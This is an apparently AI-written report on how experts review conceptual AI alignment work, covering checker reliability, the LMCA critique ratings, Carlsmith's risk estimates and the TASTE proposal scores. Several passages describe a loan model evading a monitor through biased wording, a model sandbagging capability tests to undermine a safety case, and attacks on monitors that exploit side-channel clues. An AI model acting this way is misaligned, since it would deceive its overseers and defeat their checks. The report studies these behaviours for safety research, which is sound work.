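# Expert review of conceptual AI alignment work: its cost, delay and disagreement, and what AI critics can save

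## Why conceptual alignment work is checked by people

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and keep pursuing them as the systems become more capable. Much of the work is experimental. Researchers train a model, measure how often it lies or cheats, change the training and measure again. The rest consists of definitions, threat models, research agendas and arguments that some system is safe. Nobody can run a test or write a proof to settle whether much of this second kind of work is right, so a qualified person has to read it and think about it.

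The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a metric improved, such as a model's error in predicting internet text. In "normal science", where Carlsmith also puts mathematics, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data or a derivation is correct. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue, with no later result to show who was right. Philosophy and speculation about the long-run future are standard examples.

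Whether research counts as conceptual depends on how it can be evaluated, whatever kind of thinking went into it. Relativity was an enormous conceptual leap, but it isn't conceptual research by Carlsmith's definition, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. A forecast about 2040 does count, because its true answer will come too late for anyone who must judge it today. Work can also stop being conceptual once experiments become possible. Arguments about models that behave well in training for ulterior reasons were pure theory until models became capable enough to experiment on.

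*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives a tighter definition. A question is conceptual, roughly, if people have neither realistic access to the true answer nor a widely accepted method for finding it, but can still make progress by weighing arguments.

People disagree about how much of alignment falls under this definition. Carlsmith reports meeting some who think conceptual work is basically the only kind that matters and others who think it is basically irrelevant. Carlsmith expects the full path to safe superintelligence to need a lot of conceptual work, but is cautiously optimistic that mainly experimental work could produce AI that does alignment research as well as top human experts.

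### Two examples

A lab that wants to detect deception in its models first needs to know what counts as deception. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in the survey *AI Deception*, define it by its effects and deliberately leave out intention. An output is deceptive if it leaves the receiver with a belief that conflicts with the sender's own, the receiver then acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, want to detect something narrower, a system that systematically attempts to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A stick insect fools predators without attempting to, and test examples like it would tell a lab little about a model that plans to mislead its overseers.

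Smith and colleagues discuss a model for assessing loan applications, for which the two definitions of deception can give different answers. One copy of the model summarises an application and another copy decides from the summary. Training rewarded favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. This looks like deception if it is judged by its effects. If deception requires an attempt, the answer depends on whether the model plans to conceal something or has merely picked up a habit of harsher wording. Researchers can get evidence on that by altering the prompt and seeing how the behaviour changes, but no experiment shows which definition a lab should build its detector around.

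Argument does lead to progress, though. Chen and colleagues' definition is meant to avoid claims about a model's mind, but a careful reader will notice that it refers to the sender's own belief, and so makes such a claim. Its defenders could repair the definition or explain why the reference is harmless, and either reply would advance the discussion.

A more practical conceptual question is whether a safety argument still holds for a more capable model. Developers write such arguments as safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 that rests on two claims. The first is that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and situational awareness, meaning a working knowledge of its own circumstances, to do severe harm covertly. The second is that Gemini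 lacks at least one of these, judging by tests on stand-in tasks.

If DeepMind builds a stronger successor, it can rerun the tests, but a second set of low scores would not show whether the old tasks still measure the abilities that matter, or whether the new model is underperforming on purpose. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, add that some of these abilities make a product more useful, so the developer will be working to introduce abilities that could undermine its own argument. They want such a safety case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

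*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer cannot safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers have to measure proxies instead, then judge how much the proxies show. Work that looks purely experimental also requires such judgment, because someone has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to read the results.

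### Proof checkers, experiments and readers

In this report, a checker is any person, program or procedure that gives a verdict on whether a piece of research is good or correct. Its cost is the expert hours or money needed to check one item. Its latency is the wait between submission and verdict. Its noise is the variation in verdicts on the same item that is unrelated to the item's quality. Its coverage is the share of important errors it can detect.

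A proof checker is a program that goes through a formal proof line by line and accepts it only if every line follows by the rules. Once someone has written the proof in the program's language, checking it takes little time or effort, and the same proof always gets the same verdict. The checker catches every error of inference but no errors of meaning, so a mathematician can prove a flawless theorem about "agents" from a definition that leaves out the agents people worry about. Cooper and colleagues use this kind of question, whether a formalisation faithfully represents an intuitive concept, as an example of what remains conceptual in a mathematical subject.

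Experiments that end in a score have a different gap, because the score may not measure what it is meant to measure. Researchers at Anthropic tested whether AI agents can repair common alignment failures. They chose failures that have public benchmarks, including MASK for deception and HarmBench for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). But Smith and colleagues doubt that every MASK item shows deception, since some prompts may lead the model to play a part. Repeating the test would reduce the noise in the score, but it would not settle whether those items measure deception.

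An expert reader can in principle catch any kind of error, such as a false premise, a definition that misses its target, or a test that measures the wrong thing. But expert review takes a lot of time, and its judgments can be inconsistent. Cooper and colleagues report that rating one short critique of one short text takes about 5 to 15 minutes, and Barrett's team of six spent about four person-months on a single safety case. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) describes experts who may disagree, rely on criteria they cannot fully put into words, and change their judgments over time. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that a detailed rubric does not solve this problem in the expert ratings for LMCA, their dataset of rated critiques.

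| Checker | Cost per item | Latency | Noise | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Little machine time, once someone has formalised the proof | Usually seconds to minutes | None | Every error of inference, no error in the choice of definitions |
| Experiment with a score | Computing time, plus the work of building the benchmark | Typically hours to days | Sampling error, which more runs reduce | Errors that move the score |
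| Expert reader | From 5–15 minutes (short critique) to about four person-months (safety case) | From minutes to three months in the same two cases | Readers differ, and one reader's view drifts | Any kind of error in principle, none with certainty |

Using ten readers instead of one will average out much of the noise in their judgments, at ten times the cost. But if all ten learned the subject from the same people, they may still miss the same mistake.

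### What expert checking looks like in practice

The most familiar form of expert review is peer review of a finished paper, but alignment has lacked a suitable venue for it. When the founders of the Alignment Journal set out their plans in April 2026, they complained that traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the field, that machine-learning conferences rely on rushed and weakly motivated reviewers, and that online forums rarely provide deep expert review except for the most popular work. The journal has since begun inviting papers. Its scope includes "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong", and a submission's main claim must remain significant without any particular model, dataset or benchmark.

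Reviewers for the Alignment Journal have to judge three things. The paper's claims must deserve belief, which for a conceptual paper means that its arguments are sound and its caveats are as prominent as they are serious. The paper must advance a principled understanding of intelligent systems. It should also be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read at that moment, which is a much higher bar than being useful to somebody someday. An action editor runs each review under a senior editor. Under the April plans, reports are nominally due in four weeks. One reviewer also writes a short public assessment of each accepted paper, including its weaknesses, because a bare accept or reject decision leaves out most of what the reviewers learned.

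Red-teaming is more hostile, because the reader deliberately searches for the weakest step in an argument. Barrett's team had the stated aim of showing that the system was unsafe, to offset the authors' natural wish to confirm their own case. Each member first read DeepMind's document alone to avoid being influenced by the others' opinions. Later, two members took one branch of the argument each, listed every reason they could find for doubting a step, and criticised each other's lists. The team also built three worked-out arguments against relying on the safety case.

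The reviewers' search for counterexamples shows that the method is useful but fallible, and that a red team's objections need checking too. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and had inferred that a misaligned AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers cited two accidents that caused great harm without stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The CrowdStrike example seriously weakens the assumption. The Knight Capital example is weaker evidence, because the team had itself set the threshold for severe harm at $1 billion in losses,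 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. DeepMind could also reply that a saboteur, unlike a careless engineer, has to conceal their intent.

In the remaining form of review, a senior researcher decides which proposal somebody should pursue. Researchers call this skill research taste, which the AI Alignment Forum's *Research Taste* entry defines as the "intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". The judgment is partly a forecast, because there is no finished argument to examine yet. Bowkis and colleagues count steering research among the tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Besides ranking individual proposals, someone must judge whether the whole collection is broad enough. Feedback is also poor, because a lab that turns down a good idea never learns what it missed if nobody else takes the idea up.

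### Agreement, reliability and accuracy

Because there is no answer key, the people who run such reviews usually compare reviewers with one another. Suppose Ana and Ben each score ten proposals, A to J, using every mark from 1 to 10 once. Ana's marks are 1 to 10 in order, and Ben's are 4, 1, 3, 2, 7, 6, 5, 10, 8, 9. Ten proposals make 45 possible pairs, and the reviewers agree on a pair if they prefer the same proposal. They disagree on A and B, for example, because Ana prefers B and Ben prefers A. In total they disagree on 9 pairs and agree on 36, so their agreement rate is 36/45, or 80%.

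The baseline for this figure is 50%, because a reviewer who tossed a coin for each pair would match Ana half the time on average. In a small sample, agreement can be high by chance. If Ben had judged only five separate pairs by coin toss, he would have had a 19% chance of matching Ana on at least four.

Reliability measures something related, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items. Treat each score as the proposal's quality plus the reviewer's noise. Then

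reliability = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

Reliability runs from 0, where the scores are all noise, to 1, where they contain none. If two reviewers' noise is independent and equally large, the correlation between their scores estimates reliability. For Ana and Ben, it is 0.83. When scores follow a bell curve, a reliability of *r* gives an agreement rate of 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, with the angle in radians. At a reliability of 0.5, two reviewers agree on 67% of pairs even though half the variation in their scores is noise.

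The measures also respond to different faults. If Ben had ranked the proposals exactly as Ana did but marked each one three points lower, they would agree on the order of every pair. Reliability would still fall to about 0.67, because some of the variation would now come from Ben's severity. The simple correlation would not reflect this difference. Ben's severity matters if a lab funds every proposal above a fixed mark, but not if it funds the best three.

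Neither measure is the same as accuracy, though agreement does limit it. Where Ana and Ben disagree about which proposal is better, one of them is wrong, so with 80% agreement their average accuracy can be at most 90%. It could be as low as 10% if they are both wrong on every pair where they agree. As an example of shared error, Bowkis and colleagues give the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. Two eminent reviewers in 1880 would readily have agreed that it existed. It took the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 to make physicists give it up, and no such experiment is within reach for conceptual work. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) concedes that automated consistency checks have the same limit, because logic alone gives no warning when all the experts share a mistaken answer.

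The reliability formula has the same problem. If Ana and Ben both favor proposals written in fashionable vocabulary, both will score those proposals higher, and the formula will count their shared bias as quality. Still, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used researchers' agreement in place of the truth to test whether AI models can judge research proposals, because nothing better was available.

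### Cheap proposals and scarce readers

Expert review becomes a bigger problem when the supply of conceptual work is no longer limited by the number of people able to write it. Cooper and colleagues expect that once models can do risk-reducing work at the level of human experts, the output of AI, with or without human help, might far exceed what people produce unaided. Each piece would still take as long to read. At ten minutes each, a thousand short arguments would take one expert about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work, and full proposals take longer. Alignment is also a young field, and few people's verdicts on such work would carry much weight. People disagree about whether checking a piece of research takes less effort than producing it.

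Bowkis and colleagues sketch a later stage of automation in which AI agents propose the research directions and increasingly assemble the safety evidence, while people evaluate the results and allocate resources, much as a funding body does with its grants. Applicants to a funding body usually spend weeks on an application, which limits how many it has to review, but no such limit applies to proposals from AI agents. Carlsmith fears that if AI speeds up the building of more capable systems while safety work still waits on slow, scarce humans, the humans will probably run out of time.

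## Asking reviewers to rate arguments instead of conclusions

Well-informed people disagree so widely on large conceptual questions about AI that averaging expert reviewers' answers about whether a conclusion is true means little.

A well-documented example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which splits the case for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold: (1) people will be able to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at important tasks (65%); (2) there will be strong incentives to build them (80%); (3) it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%); (4) some deployed systems will seek power in this way and cause enormous damage (65%); (5) this will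 grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%); and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential (95%). The probabilities multiply to about 5%. By May 2022, Carlsmith's overall estimate had risen above 10%.

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that employed Carlsmith, asked outside readers to review a draft of his report. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects twelve of the reviews with each reviewer's probabilities. The overall estimates range from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (the alignment researcher Nate Soares), a ratio of almost four million. Without the two lowest estimates, the ratio is still about 190.

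| Reviewer | Safe systems are much harder to build | Power-seeking ends in permanent disempowerment | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 75% | 95% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Neel Nanda | 70% | 64% | 9% |
| Joe Carlsmith | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

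Some of this spread comes from the way Carlsmith divided the question. Soares rejected the six-way split and gave three probabilities instead. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but Kokotajlo's stated estimate was 65%, partly out of worry about the "multiple-stage fallacy". This is the concern that people who break an event into many steps may put too low a probability on each one, and multiplying compounds the error. Garfinkel's six probabilities multiply to 0.4%. In a comment under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Garfinkel was surprised that the figure was so small, having expected closer to a couple of percent. The same person, with the same beliefs, can therefore give answers several times apart depending on whether someone asks for the total or the parts.

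The forecasting company Good Judgment later put nearly the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Their combined estimate was 1%. They thought the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did and the last three much less likely, which the totals alone could not show. For permanent disempowerment they gave 5%, against Carlsmith's 40%.

Long discussion does not necessarily bring people's conclusions closer together either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks in 2023 in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics read, debated and made forecasts. The worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well,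 so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

People who disagree about a conclusion may still agree about the quality of the argument for it. Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* calls the report "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned" but its 5% risk estimate much too low. Garfinkel, answering Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, found the report much clearer than almost all other writing on the subject, and "very reasonable and balanced". But praise for a whole report can hide doubts about particular steps, which someone running a review needs to know about. Garfinkel, for example, was unconvinced by one important step, the argument that AI systems with many different goals would all have reason to seek power.

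### Rating one objection at a time

In LMCA, which Cooper and colleagues built, a rater reads a position (a text that argues for something) and a critique of it, then judges only how good the critique is. The idea is that people can often agree on this without agreeing about the position. Suppose Alice argues for utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare, and Bob replies that the theory fails when the amount of welfare is infinite. If Alice has already limited her argument to finite cases, a utilitarian and an opponent of utilitarianism can both see that Bob's objection is nearly irrelevant.

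The positions cover AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and other subjects. One is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think impossible. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

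One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". That is a mistake, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, which is a matter of fact. Another critique is aimed at the second premise, which looks factual but is a moral claim. If all her beliefs are true, then whenever she believes that somebody ought to do something, they ought to do it. Three raters scored both critiques from 0 to 1 on each of the rubric's seven items. The table gives their scores in the order Oesterheld, Cooper, Nguyen.

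| Item | What the rater judges | Critique of the first premise | Critique of the second premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would lose if the claims under attack were false | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
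| Clarity | How well a reader can pin down its meaning after some effort | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

The bad critique is clear, concise and aimed at something essential, so a single impression of its quality could mislead. The AI model Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9 overall.

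Correctness is also separate from strength. A critique that only corrects a minor date may be entirely true but do the position no harm, while a critique with one devastating argument and several false asides can have full strength and low correctness. The single-issue score describes a critique's focus, not its quality. For the overall score, raters multiply strength by centrality, then adjust for insight, clarity, errors and padding.

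Cooper and colleagues use strength and centrality only as a product, because raters often cannot tell which of the two scores a weakness should lower. For example, a critic might claim that a voting system fails an extremely important criterion, when the system does fail it but the criterion is trivial. One rater might take the critique's target to be the claim that the system meets every important criterion, and give high centrality and low strength. Another might take the target to be the claim that the system meets this particular criterion, and give low centrality and high strength. Their scores differ even though they agree about how much damage the critique does.

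The ratings of a real critique of approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like, show the same thing. The critique targets the claim that approval voting frees people from voting strategically. It describes a voter who likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If C is sure to lose and B might beat A, the voter should vote for A alone, which is a strategic choice. Cooper rated the critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while Lukas Finnveden rated it 0.34 and 0.94. Multiplying centrality by strength gives 0.34 for Cooper and 0.32 for Finnveden, and both gave the critique 0.35 overall.

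Multiplying centrality by strength also keeps critics from losing marks on these two ratings for trying a second objection that fails. Suppose a position rests entirely on two claims, and a critic attacks both but refutes only the one that supports 40% of the position. Centrality is 1 and strength is 0.4. If the critic had attacked only that claim, centrality would be 0.4 and strength would be 1. The product is 0.4 in both cases. The failed objection lowers the critic's correctness score instead.

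### Six raters and 52 critiques

To measure how much people agree when using the rubric, Cooper and colleagues had four to six people rate each of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Alexander Kastner rated all of them, Lukas Gloor rated 43 and Finnveden rated 23. Nobody saw anyone else's first ratings. Cooper did not know which critiques belonged to the test, though the other raters usually did. The group then discussed the critiques for 7 to 8 hours over two meetings, and spent some more time discussing them in writing. They could revise their scores only in response to a point about the critique itself, not merely because others disagreed.

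Cooper and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of ratings with a weighted average of the differences on each item:

loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (strength × centrality) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue,

where each term stands for the absolute difference between the two ratings on that item. The weights add up to 1, so if the ratings differ by 0.1 on every term, the loss is 0.1. The formula changes if the human rater whose scores serve as the standard gives a clarity below 0.5. The loss is then half the difference in overall score plus half the difference in clarity, because the other scores mean little if the rater could not tell what the critique said.

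The loss for the approval-voting critique is small. Cooper and Nguyen gave it 0.35 and 0.27 overall, with products of 0.335 and 0.275, and did not differ on the other terms, so the loss is 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.06, or about 0.05. Cooper and Oesterheld's ratings of a critique about freedom, one of the worst disagreements in the test, give a loss of about 0.40.

In the test, raters' first scores differed from the average of everyone's final scores by a mean of 0.081 to 0.127, depending on the rater. After discussion, their final scores differed from it by 0.058 to 0.069. On the 23 critiques that all six people rated, the range fell from between 0.064 and 0.149 to between 0.044 and 0.065. These differences are slightly too small, because the average includes each rater's own final scores.

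Most of the large disagreements shrank until no two raters were more than 0.3 apart, but three stayed large. The raters also largely agreed on the strength of one critique, even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was right. The method is meant to produce this kind of agreement, but this is only one critique.

Rechecking one's own ratings also helped, even before discussion. Before seeing anyone else's ratings, Cooper rechecked the vast majority of her own, with AI ratings available for comparison. Her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077, most of the way to the level the raters reached after discussion. Some of that gain may be specific to Cooper, who had rated many of the critiques under earlier versions of the rubric and may simply have been updating old scores to fit the newer rubric. But rechecking takes up only one person's time rather than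 the whole group's, as a meeting would.

Outside the test, two raters who have not conferred disagree more. Oesterheld's ratings of 209 critiques had an average loss of 0.139 against Cooper's first ratings, while Nguyen's had 0.151 and Kastner's 0.159. By August 2026 Cooper and colleagues estimated that an ideal judge would score only about 85 out of 100 on LMCA because the human ratings are noisy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that this score is the correlation with the experts' average overall rating, times 100. If the noise is independent, the square of that correlation, about 0.72, is the reliability of the human ratings, so roughly a quarter of their variation is noise.

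### What the raters disagreed about

Differences of interpretation caused most of the disagreements that were hard to resolve. Raters sometimes disagreed about what a position was meant to establish, and therefore about whether a critique addressed anything important. Vague critiques were a particular problem because a rater who already knew the objection a critique hinted at might read it into the text, while another rater gave credit only for what was written. Some AI-written critiques seemed to make a correct point by accident, then showed that the model had not understood it.

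*Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020), a study of how people rate everyday arguments online, gives a simple example of two annotators who read the same forum post but in effect rated different arguments. One missed the post's irony and rated its effectiveness very low, while the other saw the irony and thought it made the post highly effective.

Raters also disagreed about whether an objection was "priced in", Cooper and colleagues' term for an objection that the position already takes into account. One position in the test is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, and relocate households if quotas fail. The critique is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it restricts choice, so the critique might add nothing. Or it might identify a drawback that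 the position wrongly ignores. The four raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70, and this remained one of the three large disagreements.

Raters also have to decide how much background knowledge to assume. One position is that choosing a deaf embryo during fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique of it appeals to the view that an act can only be wrong if it is worse for some particular person. The deaf child would otherwise not have existed, so the choice isn't worse for that child. Many people find this view attractive at first, but philosophers know serious objections to it. The critique looks fairly strong if a rater ignores those objections, but weaker if they are taken into account.

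Clashes of intuition were rarer, but discussion did little to resolve them. In the test, one position is that poverty does not make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removes their legs just after birth. Both live under the same constraint, so it seems odd to call only one of them free to walk. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, and the other three raters gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. Raters' intuitions here depend partly on what they already think freedom is, so their views on the conclusion affect how they rate the argument. The same happens when a position rests openly on a contested claim, such as the existence of God, and the critique simply denies it.

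Other, more mundane disagreements arose when raters misjudged by eye what share of a critique's claims was correct, and they usually settled these quickly once they talked. In the middle of the strength scale, between about 0.2 and 0.8, two raters sometimes differed by up to 0.3 without finding a concrete reason. Near the ends of the scale, even a difference between 0.01 and 0.1 usually had an explanation.

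### How much subjectivity is left

Cooper and colleagues conclude that rating arguments can substantially reduce subjectivity but cannot remove it. The comparison with the Forecasting Research Institute's project seems to support them, since 7 to 8 hours of discussion increased agreement about critiques more than eight weeks did about forecasts of catastrophe. But the institute recruited people because they disagreed, whereas the LMCA raters were collaborators and colleagues. A fair test would have the same people score both the critiques and the conclusions of the 19 positions, before and after discussion. Cooper and colleagues report no such test, so nobody knows how much of the agreement comes from rating arguments instead of conclusions and how much from who the raters were.

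The people who designed the rubric also did most of the rating, and one of the positions was a blog post by Oesterheld. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the August 2026 version, so at most 695 of its 2,140 ratings came from anyone else. An AI system or new reviewer that matches these ratings is therefore mostly matching Cooper's. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have disagreed over intuitions more often.

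The choice of critiques probably also makes agreement look easier to reach. The average overall score in the 2025 version was only a little over 0.3, and raters can agree closely on a plainly bad critique. AI-written critiques were disproportionately weak, and raters could often guess a critique's source even though the rating form hid it.

Research on ordinary arguments gives more reason for caution, because raters disagreed a great deal even when judging arguments instead of conclusions. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) describes texts that three experts scored on 15 aspects of quality. Their agreement ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a survey of such datasets, finds that agreement is generally moderate and that some aspects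 of quality are more subjective to rate than others. These figures are not directly comparable with the LMCA losses, and the experts rated qualities such as emotional appeal that LMCA leaves out. But they make it unlikely that rating arguments instead of conclusions is enough to produce agreement. The detailed rubric, the shared context and the discussion probably produced much of the agreement in LMCA.

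Reviewers can fully agree about a critique without settling whether the conclusion at issue is true. The critique of Aunt Dahlia's second premise completely refutes that argument, but somebody may have a better argument from facts to morals. A reviewer also can't judge a position by adding up the scores of several critiques, because two objections may attack the same weakness, and the position may have other support. Thorstad and Kokotajlo could in principle agree on the score of every objection to Carlsmith's report and still reach very different conclusions, because they start from different expectations about how the world works. The Forecasting Research Institute found a difference of this kind between its worried participants, who put more weight on theoretical arguments with many steps, and its sceptics, who doubted that such arguments are much use for forecasting.

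### Wording a review question

Because interpretation causes so much of the trouble, whoever runs a review should write down the exact claim and send it with the objection. Reviewers also need to know what background they may assume and when to treat an objection as already accounted for. Under LMCA's rubric, an objection qualifies only if it is clear that anyone who would write the position already knows the point. Raters should also read the position fairly literally. If it is ambiguous, they should mainly consider the plausible reading on which the critique is weakest, so that a critic cannot succeed by attacking a careless phrase.

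Each question should cover only one judgment. Open Philanthropy asked Carlsmith's reviewers whether the report was "clear, reasonable, and convincing", and Garfinkel had to answer in three parts, with a confident yes to "clear" and "reasonable" but some uncertainty about "convincing". A single score would have hidden those differences.

A simpler question does not necessarily get more consistent answers. In *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019), Shai Gretz and colleagues asked online workers whether they would recommend that a friend use an argument as it stood in a speech, regardless of their own opinion. The workers only had to answer yes or no, but they still had to decide for themselves what makes an argument worth recommending, and their average agreement was 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment*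 (2020) calls this approach an extreme simplification that does not seem to improve agreement.

For the objection to Google DeepMind's safety case that cites the CrowdStrike accident, a usable question might read:

> The safety case assumes that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. The objection is that a faulty software update in July 2024 crashed 8.5 million machines. Losses above $1 billion count as severe. Assume that the authors know software faults can be expensive, but had not considered this incident. If you had found the assumption fully convincing beforehand, how much of your confidence in it should the objection remove, from 0 (none) to 1 (all)? Please say in one sentence how you understood the assumption.

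This question covers only the objection's strength. The organiser should ask separately how much of the safety case would be lost if the assumption were false, and can then multiply the two answers. Reviewers are asked for only one sentence to limit their work. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a follow-up to LMCA, notes that writing out full reasoning demands much more of experts than giving a rating, and that LMCA contains few comments from its raters. One sentence is often enough to show that two reviewers scored different claims.

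Reviewers should then recheck their own scores once before they see anyone else's. If they meet afterwards, they can start with score differences larger than 0.3 and leave small differences in the middle of the scale alone. If a decision depends on the conclusion itself, the organiser should ask reviewers for their view of it separately, so that a reviewer who rejects the conclusion can still give a strong argument for it a high score.

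## How far reviewers disagree about proposals and papers

Even with a well-worded question, an organiser cannot know how noisy the answers are until several people have judged the same items without conferring. The best evidence for AI safety proposals comes from TASTE, for which Baig and colleagues had ten researchers score 135 proposals. These proposals are for experiments on AI models, so they are not conceptual work. TASTE is still the closest case with figures because, as with conceptual work, nobody can run an experiment to find out in advance which proposal is better.

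### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

The researchers had six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in answer to 45 questions, modeling them on the projects that researchers pitch to Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. For each question, Baig and colleagues kept three of 80 drafts for their quality and variety, and had Claude polish them to about 250 words.

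One proposal concerns monitoring systems that developers build to catch models trying to do harm. Developers usually test such a system by letting an attacker read its rules. A model that works inside the system might also pick up clues the rules don't mention, such as response delays. The proposal is to compare attacks made with and without records of those clues to find out which ones developers should hide. A reviewer has to guess whether the clues will matter, whether the test will be realistic enough, and whether the answer is worth four months of two people's time.

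Researchers scored each proposal from 1 (a typical idea from an AI model) to 5 (what a full-time, experienced researcher would propose). They also rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. The instructions allowed ties and asked for a few well-founded preferences instead of guesses.

Four researchers independently judged each set of three proposals, spending about six minutes per proposal. They then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, for about four minutes per proposal, and each researcher scored the proposals again.

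Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences only with those of the two people in the other pair. This is a good safeguard, since two people who have just talked may agree out of politeness or because one has passed a mistake on to the other. The table shows how often researchers agreed with someone from the other pair, leaving out ties, with the number of preferences in brackets.

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
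|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| All | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

Working alone, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more often than if they had tossed coins. After discussion, they agreed 49% of the time, a drop small enough to be chance. Agreement rose only among judgments made with strong confidence.

Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise from 53% to 68%, but the first figure covers everyone before discussion, and the second covers only confident people after it. Among confident judgments, the rise is 9 points, with a margin of error of about 17. Even this comparison uses different sets of judgments before and after discussion, because researchers could change their stated confidence after talking. Discussion may therefore have improved their opinions or taught them which ones to trust.

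One researcher gave 30 of the 58 confident preferences after discussion, and agreed with outsiders on 62% of them, compared with 59% of all that researcher's solo preferences. Six others gave the remaining 28 and agreed with outsiders on about 75% of them, while three researchers gave none. All seven who gave confident preferences agreed with outsiders more often on those than on their solo preferences overall. This is encouraging, but six of the seven gave eight or fewer confident preferences each.

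Baig and colleagues also tried averaging each confident researcher's solo score with the discussion partner's. This gave 57%, so they conclude that discussion adds something that averaging does not. The comparison is based on 44 preferences against 58, too few to be sure. They later collected judgments on 24 more questions from only four of the researchers, with proposals generated somewhat differently, and found much lower agreement.

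### Converting agreement into correlation

Many studies of peer review report correlations instead of agreement rates. To compare them with TASTE, turn round the earlier formula for the agreement rate:

r = sin(π(p − ½))

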